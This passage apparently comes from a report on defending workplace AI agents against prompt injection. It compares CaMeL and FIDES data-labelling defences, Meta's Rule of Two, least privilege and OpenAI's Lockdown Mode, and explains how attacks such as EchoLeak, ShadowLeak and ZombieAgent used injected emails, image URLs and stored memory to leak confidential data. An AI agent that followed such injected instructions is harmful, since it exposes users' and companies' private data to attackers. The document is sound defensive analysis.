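| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
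| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With FIDES, the rules reduced task completion by less in three of the four groups, but completion was still about 34 points lower on average than for an agent with no rules. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the hidden results. With o1, a stronger model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intentional. If an outside file tells the agent to make a payment, FIDES blocks the payment, even when the employee wants it made.

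Labelling was also easier in the test than it would be in a company. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from, so it would have to either mark much more of its data as untrusted, causing the agent to fail more tasks, or guess which data to mark and miss some attacks.

These defences can also greatly increase the amount of text an agent processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the text processing of an undefended agent. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

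### The EchoLeak email with labels

Suppose Copilot had used such labels when the EchoLeak email arrived. An employee asks about parental leave, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email and an internal personnel document.

| Text | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's email | No | The attacker and the employee |
| The personnel document | Yes | All staff |
| An answer based on both | No | The employee |

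The planning model never receives the email, but the model without tools must read it to help with the answer. The injected text may cause that model to add an image whose URL contains confidential text. The finished answer is untrusted, and only the employee is permitted to read it.

FIDES in its standard form would then display the answer, and the data would leak. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that a developer can check answers too. To stop EchoLeak, the software would have to treat each request for an external image as a message to whoever receives it. The second rule would then block the image, because loading it would send the attacker text that only the employee may read.

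The software would also need to know that the Teams server passed requests on to other sites. If an administrator had listed that server as internal, the rule would have allowed the image, much as Copilot's content security policy did. Labels therefore depend on an accurate record of who can read the data sent to each destination. Allow lists depend on the same information, and this is their weakness too.

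The same rule would block some legitimate requests. An employee might ask Copilot to show a courier's map for a delivery, using the tracking number in an internal purchase record. Loading the map would send the number to the courier, so the rule would block it because the courier isn't on the record's list of readers. The company could approve the courier in advance or ask the employee for approval each time, but it would have to do the same for every other supplier whose pages employees want to see.

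Labels would work better than an allow list against the GitHub attack. Private code has few permitted readers and anyone can read a public repository, so a rule that checks the labels would block text from moving from the private code to the public repository. Labels would help less against one-click attacks such as SearchLeak, because the attacker's instructions arrive in the user's message, which CaMeL and FIDES both treat as trusted. CaMeL's planning model would have written a plan to carry out those instructions, and only a rule about where the data may go could still have prevented the theft.

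Rules can also fail because they leave something out. The defence in *The Same Zero* checked where a tool was sending data by looking at fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool named its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them.

### The Rule of Two, least privilege and restricted modes

Companies that can't redesign an agent can still limit what it can do. Under the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta proposed in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: it reads untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers attacks that do damage without sending data out, as in Prompt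 Mines.

Many workplace agents are useful because they combine all three. To follow the rule without supervision, Copilot would have had to ignore email from outside the company or stop loading anything from outside servers. The rule also covers only one session, which leaves a gap if the agent has a memory. ZombieAgent exploited that gap, and to close it a company would have to treat stored memories as untrusted input too.

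A company can also limit an agent to the tools and data it needs, following the principle of least privilege. One automated version asks the model to discard unneeded tools before it starts. In *The Same Zero*, this reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to zero, but the agent then completed only 25% of its tasks. Costa and colleagues still counted 20 successful attacks against the same method, because it can't remove a tool that both the user and the attacker need. A person who sets up an agent for one job can often make a better choice about what it can access. An agent that sorts sales leads, for instance, may have no reason to read the records of established customers, which SalesBleed exposed.

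OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT more severely, turning off or limiting features that could send data out. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 as an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security staff. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so an attacker's server receives no live request. That would have blocked the route ShadowLeak used to send data out. The user loses access to current information, which is a reasonable trade for someone handling an acquisition but a poor one for an employee who compares suppliers' prices all day.

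### What workplace products had adopted

By December 2026, protections that lower the odds of a successful attack were more common than fixed rules. Copilot, Gemini, Notion AI and Claude's browser extension all try to detect injected text. Some products also had fixed rules, but mostly for one kind of data or action. Anthropic's page-fetching tool and ChatGPT both decide whether to open some web addresses based on where the address came from, in effect a source label for addresses alone. Salesforce's Trusted URLs and the optional approval rule in Google's Workspace Studio depend on where data is going, as the second FIDES rule does. Lockdown Mode was the clearest example of a product giving up features for security.

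The evidence for CaMeL and FIDES comes from benchmarks, not from use in a company. Microsoft's researchers published FIDES in May 2025, the month Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak. Reports of repairs to Copilot since then describe fixes for particular links, images, files and services, and do not mention labels that follow the data. More than a year later, the ReLeak researchers could still use an outsider's email to direct what Copilot did with confidential data.
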